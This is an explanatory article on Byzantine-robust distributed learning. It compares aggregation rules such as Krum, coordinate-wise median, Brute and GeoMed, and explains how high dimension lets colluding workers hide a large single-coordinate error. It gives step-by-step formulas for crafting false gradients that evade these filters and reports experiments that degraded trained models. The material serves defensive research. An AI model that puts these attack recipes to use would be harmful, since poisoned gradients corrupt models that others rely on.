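# How high dimension helps Byzantine attackers, and the Bulyan aggregation rule

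## Training with faulty workers: the setting and the two basic filters

Byzantine-robust distributed learning studies how to train one machine learning model on many machines when some of them may send false results. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the term "Byzantine" to distributed computing in 1982 for components that can fail in any way, including by coordinated deceit. The main defence in machine learning is the aggregation rule, the function that combines everything the machines send into a single update of the model. Several research groups published Byzantine-robust rules in 2017 and 2018, some with proofs that training converges even when a minority of the machines are bad. Bulyan, a rule from 2018, addresses a problem that the earlier proofs leave open. When a model has very many parameters, a false vector can be close to the honest ones and still do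 a great deal of damage.

### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. Training lowers a cost function Q, which measures how badly the model does on its data. The gradient of Q is a vector whose entries give the slope of Q in each parameter, and gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by estimating the gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. Each estimate is noisy but correct on average.

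To share out the work, a server holds the parameters and n workers compute gradients. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to every worker.
2. Each honest worker draws its own mini-batch, computes a gradient estimate $V_i$ and sends it back.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F to the n vectors and takes a step of size $\gamma_t$: $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t\, F(V_1,\dots,V_n)$.

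Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) analyse this loop in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They assume the server is reliable and count a vector that fails to arrive as zero.

The ordinary choice for F is the mean, and a single bad worker is enough to break it. Take five workers and a model with one parameter. Four honest workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. An attacker who runs the fifth and wants the average to be −10 sends −54; the five numbers then sum to −50, and the mean is −10. Weighting the workers differently does not help. For any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$ and any target vector U, worker n can force the output to equal U by sending

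$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

The server could escape by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but only if it knew which worker to silence.

Replication, the classical remedy for faulty machines, works poorly in this setting. If every machine computes the same gradient from an agreed data sample, distributing the training saves no work. The machines could agree on an update instead, but they still couldn't verify that anyone computed it from real data. So the server has to judge the vectors by comparing them with each other.

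### What the attacker may do

Workers can send bad vectors by accident. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication among the causes, and notes that the risk grows when the workers are people's phones and home computers. Proofs in this field still assume the worst case, a well-informed attacker, because a rule that withstands one also withstands accidental faults such as a broken memory chip.

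*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) proposed Bulyan and describes the threat model that matters most for it. One attacker controls f of the n workers and sees the server's data and code, every worker's data and code, and every message on every channel. In each round the attacker can therefore read all n−f honest gradients and compute for as long as necessary before deciding what the f Byzantine workers will send. However, the attacker cannot alter the server's state, impersonate an honest worker or delay anyone's messages, and can influence training only by submitting f vectors per round.

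The operator fixes f, the maximum number of Byzantine workers the rule must tolerate, in advance, and no guarantee holds if there are more than f. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) describes f as a contract between the rule's designer and its user.

The model also assumes that honest workers draw their mini-batches independently from the same data distribution, so their vectors scatter around the true gradient. Without that common centre, a vector's distance from the rest would be weak evidence that its sender is faulty.

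### Krum: comparing whole vectors

Two colluding workers can defeat the obvious distance-based rule, which outputs the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, with five honest values within about one unit of zero. One Byzantine worker sends 600 and the other sends 100. The 600 pulls the mean of all seven values to about 100. The vector nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks the second attacker's 100.

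The server can also search every group of n−f vectors for the most tightly packed one. This works, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of workers. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault calculate that with 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, a server that checks a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one update.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, gets most of the benefit cheaply by ignoring distant vectors. For each received vector $V_i$ the server finds the n−f−2 other vectors nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

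$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \|V_i - V_j\|^2 ,$$

where $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of those n−f−2 neighbours. Krum outputs the vector with the lowest score, unchanged. In the example each vector has three neighbours. An honest vector scores a few units at most, while the value 100 scores roughly 3 × 100² = 30,000, so the trick with the accomplice fails.

The neighbourhood of $V_i$ contains n−f−2 vectors so that at least one honest vector always falls outside it. Of the n−1 vectors other than $V_i$, f+1 are left out, and at most f of those can be Byzantine. Every neighbour of an honest vector, Byzantine or not, is therefore no farther away than some other honest vector. This means the noise in the honest vectors limits how high their scores can be, and Krum can pick a Byzantine vector only if it scores at least as low. Whichever vector Krum picks, honest or Byzantine, is guaranteed to lie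 about as close to the honest vectors as their own noise would put it, up to a factor that depends on n and f.

Krum requires n ≥ 2f+3. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues divides by the number of honest vectors among any vector's neighbours, which they bound below by n−2f−2, so this bound must be at least one. They left open whether the requirement was tight. It is specific to this version of Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains a variant that uses n−f−1 neighbours and works whenever f < n/2. Bulyan builds on the original version, and its own requirement incorporates n ≥ 2f+3.

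### Median and trimming: one coordinate at a time

The second family of filters treats each of the d parameters separately. The server filters the n values it received for each parameter, without measuring distances between vectors. Yin and colleagues define the coordinate-wise median as the vector whose k-th entry is the ordinary median of the n received k-th entries. In the averaging example, the five values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −54 have the median 1.0, so the attack has no visible effect. Whenever honest workers form a majority, the median for each parameter lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

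A median discards most of the honest information, so in practice one often averages several central values. Two ways of doing this are easy to confuse. The trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues removes the same fraction of the largest and smallest values, then averages the rest. Bulyan's version, here called coordinate-wise trimming, averages the β values closest to the median. (Yin and colleagues use β for the fraction they remove.) For example, suppose we keep three of the seven values 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9. Removing two from each end leaves 0.5, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of about 0.87. The three values closest to the median of 1.0 are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.1. Coordinate-wise trimming can therefore keep only the median and values on one side of it, if the values are denser there.

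Krum accepts or rejects each vector whole, so if it accepts a vector with one bad entry, that entry goes into the model with the rest. A coordinate-wise filter can reject one entry and keep the others, but it ignores which entries came from the same vector. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which no worker sent. Bulyan applies Krum first, then a coordinate-wise filter.

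No filter eliminates the attacker's influence. Yin and colleagues show that, even for strongly convex costs (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), every algorithm has an error at least proportional to the Byzantine share of the machines, and that this error shrinks only as each machine uses more data. Even moderate Byzantine values, which are hard to tell from honest ones, can cause a significant loss.

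### Two meanings of σ

How far a false vector may stray unnoticed depends on how noisy the honest ones are, and there are two natural ways to measure that noise. Let s be the standard deviation of honest gradients on one coordinate. Let σ be the deviation of the whole vector, meaning the root-mean-square distance between an honest gradient and the true one. Squared deviations add up across coordinates, so if all coordinates are equally noisy then σ² = d·s², or

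$$\sigma = s\sqrt{d} .$$

With a million parameters and s = 0.01, σ is 10. Typically, no single entry is off by more than a few hundredths, but the whole vector is ten units from the true gradient.

The literature uses σ for both the per-coordinate and the whole-vector deviation, so it is easy to misread results when comparing papers. In the Krum paper of Blanchard and colleagues, σ is the per-coordinate deviation (they write the whole-vector variance as dσ²), and the same holds for *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018). El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault use σ for the whole vector in the 2018 Bulyan paper, then return to the per-coordinate meaning in 2019. With a million parameters, confusing the two makes a bound wrong by a factor of a thousand. From here on, s is the deviation of one coordinate and σ is that of the whole vector, and formulas from papers that use the other convention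 are converted to match.

### What (α, f)-Byzantine resilience promises

Blanchard and colleagues also supplied the standard by which the early rules claimed to be safe. Write g for the true gradient and F for the rule's output when up to f of the n vectors are Byzantine. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees (90 excluded), if two conditions hold. The first is

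$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g \rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0 .$$

The first condition requires the average output to have a definite component along the true gradient, so that on average each step goes downhill. The second limits the output's size by requiring that its second, third and fourth moments not exceed a combination of the moments of an honest gradient. The average is only over the honest workers' random mini-batches. The definition assumes nothing about the Byzantine vectors, which may depend on all the honest ones.

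The angle α comes from a ball of radius r around the tip of g, with r smaller than the length of g. If the average output lies in that ball, it makes an angle of at most α with g, where sin α = r/‖g‖, and the inequality follows. The proof for Krum uses this argument, which is why authors in the field speak of a cone of angle α around the true gradient. The inequality alone doesn't guarantee that the average output lies in that cone, because it restricts only the component along g. If g is (1, 0), for example, an average output of (1, 100) satisfies the inequality but is almost perpendicular to g.

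For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues prove resilience with sin α = η(n, f)·σ/‖g‖, provided that this is less than one. The factor is

$$\eta(n,f) = \sqrt{\frac{2f\,\big[(f+1)(n-f-1)-1\big]}{n-2f-2} + 2(n-f)} .$$

For n = 7 and f = 2 it is about 7.3, so the theorem applies only while σ stays below roughly 14% of the gradient's length. Larger mini-batches reduce σ, but halving it takes four times as much data per worker.

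Blanchard and colleagues show that the gradient at $x_t$ tends to zero, assuming resilience, shrinking step sizes and some regularity conditions on Q. The derivation needs the noise condition to hold everywhere, including near flat points, where the gradient shrinks but the noise usually does not. They therefore interpret the theorem more modestly, as a guarantee that training reaches a region where ‖∇Q‖ is at most about η(n, f)·σ and the cost function is "almost flat".

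*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives a different criterion, (f, κ)-robustness, as the currently accepted one. It requires that, for every group of n−f received vectors, the squared distance from the output to the group's mean be at most κ times the average squared distance of the group's vectors from that mean. This criterion implies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience and, like it, measures error over whole vectors rather than coordinate by coordinate.

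A flat region need not contain a good model. The cost function of a neural network has many points where the gradient vanishes, including shallow minima and saddle points at which the network classifies badly. A run that ends at one of these still satisfies the convergence theorem. In 2019, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault used the term "weak" Byzantine resilience for convergence with no condition on where training ends up. An attacker who faces Krum can therefore let training converge and try to choose where it converges, using whatever deviation the distance test allows.

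## Why distance cannot tell one large error from many small ones

The deviation that a distance test allows grows with the number of parameters. Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so two vectors that differ by 0.01 on each of a million coordinates are 10 apart, and so are two that differ by 10 on one coordinate and agree on the rest. Honest gradients always differ slightly on every coordinate, which does little harm to training. A rule based only on distance has to accept these differences, and El Mhamdi and colleagues realised that it will then also accept a vector with one enormous error.

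### The spare distance around the mean

We can calculate the size of that error if we assume that each honest gradient is the true gradient plus noise, and that the noise is independent across coordinates, with mean zero and standard deviation s in each.

1. An honest gradient lies about σ = s√d from the true one, a squared distance of ds².
2. Two honest gradients each have their own noise, and the variances add. Their squared distance is about 2ds², so they lie about s√(2d) apart.
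3. An attacker sends the mean of the honest gradients plus some deviation Δ. The squared distance from this vector to an honest gradient is about ds² + ‖Δ‖². The cross term between Δ and the honest noise averages out to zero.
4. The attacker's vector is no farther from the honest gradients than they are from each other as long as

$$ds^2 + \|\Delta\|^2 \le 2ds^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \|\Delta\| \le s\sqrt{d} .$$

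For a million parameters and s = 0.01, honest gradients lie about 14 apart but only 10 from their mean. A vector at the mean would therefore be closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. An attacker can shift that vector by 10 and it will still be only about 14 from each honest gradient.

These averages are reliable when d is large. If the noise is normally distributed, the squared distance from an honest gradient to the true one typically varies by a fraction √(2/d) of its value, or 0.14% for a million parameters. Honest gradients therefore sit in a thin shell around the true gradient, and none of them is near it. In one dimension, the nearest of 30 honest values is typically about 0.04s from the true value, so an attacker who moved s away would look worse than that worker. With a million parameters, even the best honest worker is about 1,000s from the true gradient, so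 an attacker can move that far without looking worse than that worker.

The factor of two between steps 1 and 2 does not depend on the noise model. In any finite set of vectors, the average squared distance over all pairs (including each vector paired with itself) is exactly twice the average squared distance from the mean. An attacker at the mean therefore has spare distance under any kind of honest noise. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses this identity to bound Krum's lowest score by twice the honest vectors' summed squared distances from their mean.

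Honest vectors lie at nearly equal distances from the centre when their noise is independent across coordinates. If the noise were concentrated in about 50 directions, squared distances from the centre would vary by around 20%, and an honest vector could by chance lie well inside the shell, with a score that the attacker would have to beat. *How high is `high'?* (2025) criticises the limiting geometry of standard high-dimensional theory as "rather degenerate", because many researchers believe that real data lie near a low-dimensional set. That criticism concerns data sets, but gradients computed from such data may well have correlated noise too, and s√d is then only a rough guide. Unequal noise can also help the attacker. The spare distance depends on the total noise σ, so an attacker who picks a coordinate with little noise can move it by even more of its standard deviations.

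### Ways to spend the budget

The attacker has a budget of ds² in squared distance and can divide it among the coordinates at will. If the attacker changes k coordinates by equal amounts, each can move by s√(d/k). For a model with a million parameters the options include:

| Coordinates changed | Shift on each | Length of the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000s | 1,000s |
| 100 | 100s | 1,000s |
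| 10,000 | 10s | 1,000s |
| 1,000,000 | 1s | 1,000s |

Krum cannot distinguish between these rows because it uses only the distances. A person looking at the numbers would find the top row absurd, since no honest worker would send a value 1,000 standard deviations from the rest. No number in the bottom row would look suspicious, because honest values routinely stray by one standard deviation. Bulyan's second stage removes large errors like the one in the top row, and the small-shift attack later exploited small ones like those in the bottom row.

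Even a model that is small by current standards allows a large shift on one coordinate. One of the networks in the 2018 paper classifies images of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs. It has 79,510 parameters, counting weights and biases, which is enough to allow a shift of about 282 standard deviations on one coordinate.

The same problem arises in statistics. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that typical samples from a d-dimensional normal distribution with unit variance lie about √d from its mean, so a false sample at that distance looks ordinary. If a fraction ε of the samples are false and all lie √d away in the same direction, they move the average by ε√d. The pruning step in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016),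 which also compares pairs of points, removes only points much farther away than that. In one respect, Krum is worse than averaging after pruning, because it outputs a single vector. If it picks a false one, the error in the update is √d instead of ε√d.

Besides the distances between points, a server can use the variance of the data along different directions. False vectors that shift an average must share a direction, which makes the variance along it unusually large. Diakonikolas and Kane describe algorithms that find such directions and remove or down-weight the points responsible, with an error that does not grow with d. However, for normally distributed data, these guarantees require a number of samples at least proportional to d/ε². A server training a million parameters with 39 workers has far too few. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also considered such methods impractical for large models,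 since the computation required tends to grow at least with the square of d.

### Identical vectors lower each other's scores

So far the attacker's vector has had to do as well as an honest one in single comparisons. Krum scores each vector by adding up the distances to its n−f−2 nearest neighbours, which gives colluding workers a further advantage. If all f Byzantine workers send the same vector B, each copy has f−1 neighbours at distance zero. Krum ignores only distant vectors, so these zeros still count towards each copy's score.

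With identical vectors, a Byzantine worker's neighbourhood consists of f−1 twins and n−2f−1 honest vectors. Once the deviation exceeds s√d, honest vectors are closer to each other than to B, so their neighbourhoods are entirely honest. The two scores are then approximately

$$s(B) = (n-2f-1)\,(ds^2 + \|\Delta\|^2), \qquad s(V) = (n-f-2)\cdot 2ds^2 ,$$

and B has the lower one as long as

$$\|\Delta\| \le s\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{n-2f-1}} .$$

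With 39 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, each vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 28 nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins. A Byzantine vector's neighbours are 8 identical Byzantine vectors at distance zero and 20 honest ones, so its score is 20(ds² + ‖Δ‖²), while an honest vector scores 56ds². The attacker therefore wins with ‖Δ‖² up to 1.8ds², a deviation of about 1.34s√d. With f = 1 there are no identical vectors to lower the score, and the limit is s√d, as before.

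The attacker's advantage grows quickly as f approaches the largest value Krum accepts. At that value, where n = 2f+3, a Byzantine vector has only two honest neighbours, and the limit on how far the attacker can move one coordinate becomes s√(fd). If 18 of the 39 workers are Byzantine, the attacker can move one coordinate of a million-parameter model by about 4,240 standard deviations, compared with 1,340 if 9 workers are Byzantine.

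The supplement to the 2018 paper contains a similar calculation in units of δ̄, the average gap between two honest values on the same coordinate, which is about 1.13s for normally distributed noise. El Mhamdi and colleagues treat every gap as equal to this average, which understates Euclidean distances by about a fifth because squaring gives extra weight to the large gaps. For Krum at n = 2f+3, when no honest vector has a Byzantine neighbour, their formula reduces to δ̄√(fd/2), or about 0.80s√(fd). This depends on f and d in the same way as the limit above, with a slightly smaller constant.

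They also apply the method to two other rules. Brute, their name for an exhaustive search for the most tightly packed group, has a limit of δ̄√(d/2), which does not grow with f. Brute ranks groups by the largest distance between any two of their vectors, so twins bring no benefit. For GeoMed, which outputs the received vector with the smallest sum of unsquared distances, the limit grows in proportion to f rather than √f. They describe all of these as rough estimates, meant to show how the leeway depends on the settings.

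An attacker can also use the permitted distance to shift the update along the gradient. If the true gradient is short compared with the noise, a small vector pointing the opposite way lies within that distance, and Krum will pick it if enough copies arrive. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves a version of this for attackers who all send the same small negative multiple of the honest mean.

### How this fits with Krum's guarantee

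This attack is consistent with the proof that Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient. For n = 39 and f = 9, the factor η(n, f) is about 18.3, so the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues guarantees only that Krum's average output lies within 18.3σ of the true gradient. The colluding attacker moves the output by 1.34σ, well within that limit.

A gradient just over 18.3σ long is about the shortest to which the theorem applies. A deviation of 1.34σ at right angles to it turns the update by only about 4 degrees. But in a model with a million parameters, the typical entry of this gradient has size 18.3s, and an attacker who puts the whole deviation into one entry adds 1,340s to it. That parameter then receives an update about 73 times the typical size. The theorem limits the angle of the whole vector, and that angle can be small even when the error in one parameter is very large.

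*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) tightens the guarantee considerably by proving that the Krum variant with n−f−1 neighbours is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 6(1 + f/(n−2f)). For 39 workers and f = 9, this keeps the output within about 2.9σ of the honest mean, whatever the attacker does. By the score calculation for that variant, an attacker who sends copies of one vector can move the output about 1.3σ. With f = 18, the limit is 6.5σ and the attacker achieves 3.5σ. The attack reaches about half the proven limit in both cases, so a better proof could lower that limit by about half at most. Since σ is s√d, the factor √d comes from Krum itself and not from a weakness in the proof.

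### Other ways of measuring distance

Euclidean distance is one of a family. For a number p of at least 1, the p-norm of a vector x is

$$\|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} .$$

The p-norm is the Euclidean length when p = 2 and the sum of the absolute values when p = 1. If two honest gradients differ by about δ on each of the d coordinates, their p-norm distance is about δ·d^(1/p), and an attacker can place an error of about that size on a single coordinate. In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) restate this argument and attribute the problem to Krum accepting or rejecting each vector as a whole.

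Switching to p = 1 would make the problem much worse. For normally distributed noise and a million parameters, the spare distance at the mean would allow a shift of about 330,000s on one coordinate, compared with 1,000s for p = 2. Larger values of p reduce this shift, to about 55s for p = 4 and 11s for p = 10. As p increases, the largest coordinate dominates the distance more, so a single large error is harder to hide.

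As p increases, the p-norm approaches the infinity norm, which is the largest absolute entry. This removes the growth with d^(1/p), because many small errors no longer hide one large error. But the infinity norm ignores every coordinate except the largest. With normally distributed errors in a million coordinates, two honest gradients differ by about 7s on their worst coordinate, and each differs from the mean by about 5s on its worst. An attacker can therefore start from the mean and add 2s to every coordinate while staying within 7s of the honest gradients. That shift has a Euclidean length of 2,000s, twice what the Euclidean test allows a single attacker.

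El Mhamdi and colleagues adapt their attack to the infinity norm by shifting every coordinate equally instead of changing only one. In their introduction they put the attacker's margin under this norm at order d, but they do not derive it. The figure is right if the margin is the sum of the shifts over all coordinates, but the Euclidean length of the shift grows roughly as √d, as it does for Krum. No choice of p in the ℓp norm prevents both attacks, because a norm that tolerates many small errors leaves room for one large error when p is small and for a shift in every coordinate when p is large.

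### From a sideways push to a worse model

A large error on one parameter is harmful only if training does not correct it. Training usually corrects it when the loss function is convex, because the honest gradients keep pointing back towards the same minimum. When there are several minima, honest gradients lead to whichever one is downhill from the current position. If an attacker moves the model across a ridge, the honest gradients can then carry it to a different minimum.

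A constructed example shows the mechanism. Suppose that the cost depends on one parameter w through

$$\tfrac14 (w^2-1)^2 - 0.1\,w ,$$

which has a good minimum near w = 1.05 and a worse one near w = −0.95. On the way from the good minimum to the ridge, the slope reaches about 0.49. If the model has only this parameter and s = 0.01, a false value that stays among the honest ones cannot overcome such a slope. If the model has 999,999 other parameters with the same noise, the attacker can add 10 to the entry for w. With a step size of 0.1, one attacked round takes w from 1.05 to about 0.05, and a second takes it to about −0.94. The attacker can then stop. Honest gradients bring w to the worse minimum and hold it there, and the gradient tends to zero just as the convergence theorem says it should.

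El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a drawing in three dimensions. Two honest vectors point towards a deep minimum and disagree only within a plane. The attacker avoids that disagreement and uses the distance saved to tilt the Byzantine vector out of the plane, towards a shallow minimum. They put the distance available to the attacker at about √3 times the honest workers' disagreement, which is s√d for d = 3, and say that high dimension amplifies the situation by √d. The drawing does not prove that training ends in the shallow minimum.

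*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves that a related danger exists by comparing two one-parameter loss functions. The adversary can falsify each gradient by at most Δ, where Δ is no more than 1/2. For the convex loss (w−1)², gradient descent still ends with an excess loss of at most order Δ. The loss (w²−1)²/4 has minima at 1 and −1 and a peak at 0. Near the peak the true slope is smaller than Δ, so the adversary can report a slope of zero and training stalls. If training starts at a random point between −r and r, then with probability Δ/r (or with certainty, if Δ exceeds r) it stays at a loss at least 9/64 above the minimum. A smaller Δ makes this less likely but does not reduce the damage when it happens.

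In a second example, with two parameters, exact gradient descent is certain to leave a saddle point, but an adversary with a large enough Δ can keep the model there indefinitely. More generally, the paper shows that no algorithm can guarantee finding a point with a gradient smaller than Δ/2 if its gradients may be wrong by Δ. These results show that a bounded error can do lasting harm when the cost is not convex. They cover an adversary who keeps the model away from every minimum, but not one who steers it from a good minimum to a bad one.

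Only part of the argument against Krum is therefore derived mathematically. Given the noise model, the geometry determines how large a push Krum permits. Whether pushes of that size take a real network to a worse minimum is conjecture, because it depends on the shape of the network's cost function, which nobody can calculate in advance. El Mhamdi and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that neural networks usually have many minima of similar quality, in which case being pushed from one to another would do little harm. They also acknowledge that a mild disturbance can help, because noise sometimes frees training from a poor minimum.

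According to the 2018 paper, however, those similar minima are the ones that ordinary training finds. An attacker who repeatedly moves one parameter by hundreds of standard deviations can take the model to a region that honest noise would almost never reach, where the minima may be much worse. The distance also depends on the step size, because each round that the attacker wins moves the parameter by the step size times the false entry. With small steps, honest gradients have a better chance of pulling the parameter back between those rounds.

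## The 2018 single-coordinate attack and what it did to Krum

In their 2018 paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the conjecture by attacking three rules, Krum, GeoMed and Brute, during the training of two image classifiers.

### Building the false vector

All f Byzantine workers send the same vector B, which is the mean of the honest gradients with a number γ added to one coordinate k:

$$B = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} V_i \;+\; \gamma\, e_k ,$$

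where $e_k$ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. Read the n−f honest gradients and average them.
2. Find roughly the largest γ at which the rule still selects B. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate it by linear regression.
3. Have every Byzantine worker send B.

The attacker wants the largest γ at which the rule still picks B. With a smaller γ, the attack does less damage than it could. With a larger one, the rule picks an honest vector and the attacker gains nothing in that round. In the other d−1 coordinates, B is a better gradient than any single honest worker's, because averaging has removed much of the noise.

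The attacker may not need to see the honest gradients at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues remark that an unbiased gradient estimate of the attacker's own can replace the honest mean. In the noise model of the previous section, this costs a lone attacker everything: an estimate as noisy as an honest gradient is already as far from the honest vectors as they are from each other. Colluding attackers still benefit from the zero distances between their copies, and against Krum their limit becomes

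$$|\gamma| \le s\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{2(f-1)}{n-2f-1}} .$$

With 18 Byzantine workers out of 39, this limit is 4.12s√d, slightly below the 4.24s√d available to an attacker who sees everything. With 9 out of 39, it is 0.89s√d instead of 1.34s√d. The attackers can recover most of that difference by averaging gradients that their nine workers compute honestly, which raises the limit to about 1.30s√d.

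*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) questions whether the attack is practical, though it did not rerun it. It argues that the attacker must collect every honest vector before it reaches the server, then solve a regression problem that takes at least nd/ε operations for a precision of ε. For n = 100 workers, d = 10⁹ parameters and ε = 10⁻⁹, this comes to about 10²⁰ operations per round. The paper concludes that a rule like Krum can be enough against attackers whose resources are comparable to the server's.

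The attack needs far less precision than that. A γ that falls 1% short of the maximum still delivers 99% of the push, and with ε = 0.01 the same formula gives 10¹³ operations, about as many as Krum itself needs at that size. The attacker can also skip the regression. If m is the honest mean, adding γ to coordinate k changes the squared distance from m to an honest vector $V_i$ by $\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\,(m_k - V_{i,k})$, which takes only a few operations to compute, however large d is. Once the attacker has computed the distances among the honest vectors and their mean, trying another γ takes almost no extra computation. An attacker with the server's resources therefore has enough computing power to carry out the attack.

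### The other two rules

GeoMed must output one of the received vectors, so despite its name it is not the geometric median, which can be any point in space. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) uses the less confusing name "medoid" for such a rule.

Brute examines every group of n−f received vectors and measures each group's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members. It then outputs the average of the group with the smallest diameter. Later papers call the same rule minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) and trace it to a 1985 paper by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw. The number of groups is

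$$\binom{n}{f} = \frac{n!}{f!\,(n-f)!} .$$

With 11 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, there are 462 groups. With 39 workers and f = 18 there are about 62 billion, and with 57 workers and f = 27 there are 1.4 × 10¹⁶, which explains the five months per update. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) notes that the computing time is exponential in the number of faulty machines. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore tested Brute with only 6 honest and 5 Byzantine workers.

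Brute has a better guarantee than Krum. *Practical Validity Conditions* proves that if the smallest ball containing all the honest vectors has radius r, Brute's output lies within (1 + 2f/(n−f))r of the ball's centre. For 11 workers and f = 5, this distance is about 2.7r. But r is itself close to s√d when the noise is independent across coordinates, so the guarantee still permits a large error on one parameter.

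We can estimate how far each rule lets the attacker move one entry of the update by applying the previous section's score comparison to the numbers of workers in the experiments. For Brute, a false vector can deviate by slightly more than s√d, and the group that Brute selects and averages contains five such vectors and one honest one.

| Rule | MNIST network (79,510 parameters) | CIFAR-10 network (about 1,000,000 parameters) |
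|---|---|---|
| Brute (6 honest, 5 Byzantine) | 250s | 900s |
| Krum | 1,470s | 4,240s |
| GeoMed | 3,800s | 9,400s |

These are theoretical values, and real gradient noise may be less evenly spread.

### The experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues trained their network on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, using 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers for both Krum and GeoMed. They stopped the attack after epoch 50, but neither rule's model recovered in the next 950 epochs.

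The second task, CIFAR-10, consists of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The network had about a million parameters. Krum and GeoMed ran with 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers, and this time the attack continued throughout training. By epoch 1,000, Krum's accuracy had dropped by 33% and GeoMed had produced no useful model, while Brute withstood the attack.

That ranking agrees with the table, in which GeoMed allows more than twice the push that Krum does, and Brute allows about a fifth of Krum's. But Brute had a different number of workers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rule. A run with 7 honest and 4 Byzantine workers would have made a fairer comparison, because all three rules accept those numbers.

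In the paper's supplement, a higher learning rate (the step size γₜ of the training loop) made all three rules, including Brute, fail on CIFAR-10. All three also failed on MNIST against the infinity-norm variant, which shifts every coordinate equally. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) later attacked ordinary Krum with small shifts in every coordinate.

### Learning rate and batch size

The published plots include runs with initial learning rates of 1 and 0.2. If s is 0.01, a push of 4,240s is about 42, so one successful round moves the parameter by about 42 at the higher rate and about 8.5 at the lower one. By the same arithmetic, raising the learning rate fivefold lets an attacker move the parameter about as far per round against Brute as against Krum at the original rate. This may be why Brute failed in the supplement after withstanding the attack in the main experiment.

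A low learning rate is a weak defence, though. It shrinks the honest steps as much as the false ones, so an attacker whose vector is selected every round still outweighs the honest gradient and can move the parameter just as far in more rounds. An experiment with a fixed number of epochs can end before the failure appears, which makes the rule look resistant.

Larger mini-batches reduce the push, because the largest usable γ falls in proportion to the noise s while the true gradient stays the same. But cutting the push to a fifth takes 25 times as much data per worker in every round.

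### Did bad minima cause the damage?

El Mhamdi and colleagues present the results as evidence that an attacker can exploit the non-convexity of the loss function to make training converge to "ineffective models". The MNIST experiment supports this claim best. An attack like the one Yin and colleagues describe, which stalls training near a saddle point, works only while the attacker's machines send false gradients. On MNIST the damage remained after the attack ended at epoch 50, so the attacker must have left the model somewhere that honest gradients could not easily get it out of.

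That place could be a wide plateau rather than a bad minimum, because a single huge weight can saturate a network so that its outputs hardly respond to the other weights and the gradient almost vanishes. The model may also have been recovering slowly. If the learning rate shrinks over time, as the convergence theorem requires, honest steps after epoch 50 are smaller than the steps that did the damage. Restarting the damaged model with a fresh learning rate would have helped distinguish these explanations. The paper reports its results mostly as curves and contains no direct test of the bad-minimum explanation.

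The CIFAR-10 experiment is even less informative on this point because the attack never stopped. The low accuracy may reflect constant disturbance rather than where training would have settled.

Krum's theorem may also not have applied, since it requires the noise σ to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, measured this ratio over the first 100 steps of training and compared it with the limit for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring vectors. With 18 workers and f = 5, the ratio must stay below about 0.08, and even mini-batches of 256 examples did not bring it that low. When the condition fails, the honest workers' gradients can differ so much that the Byzantine minority controls the update, and training can go wrong even without a bad minimum.

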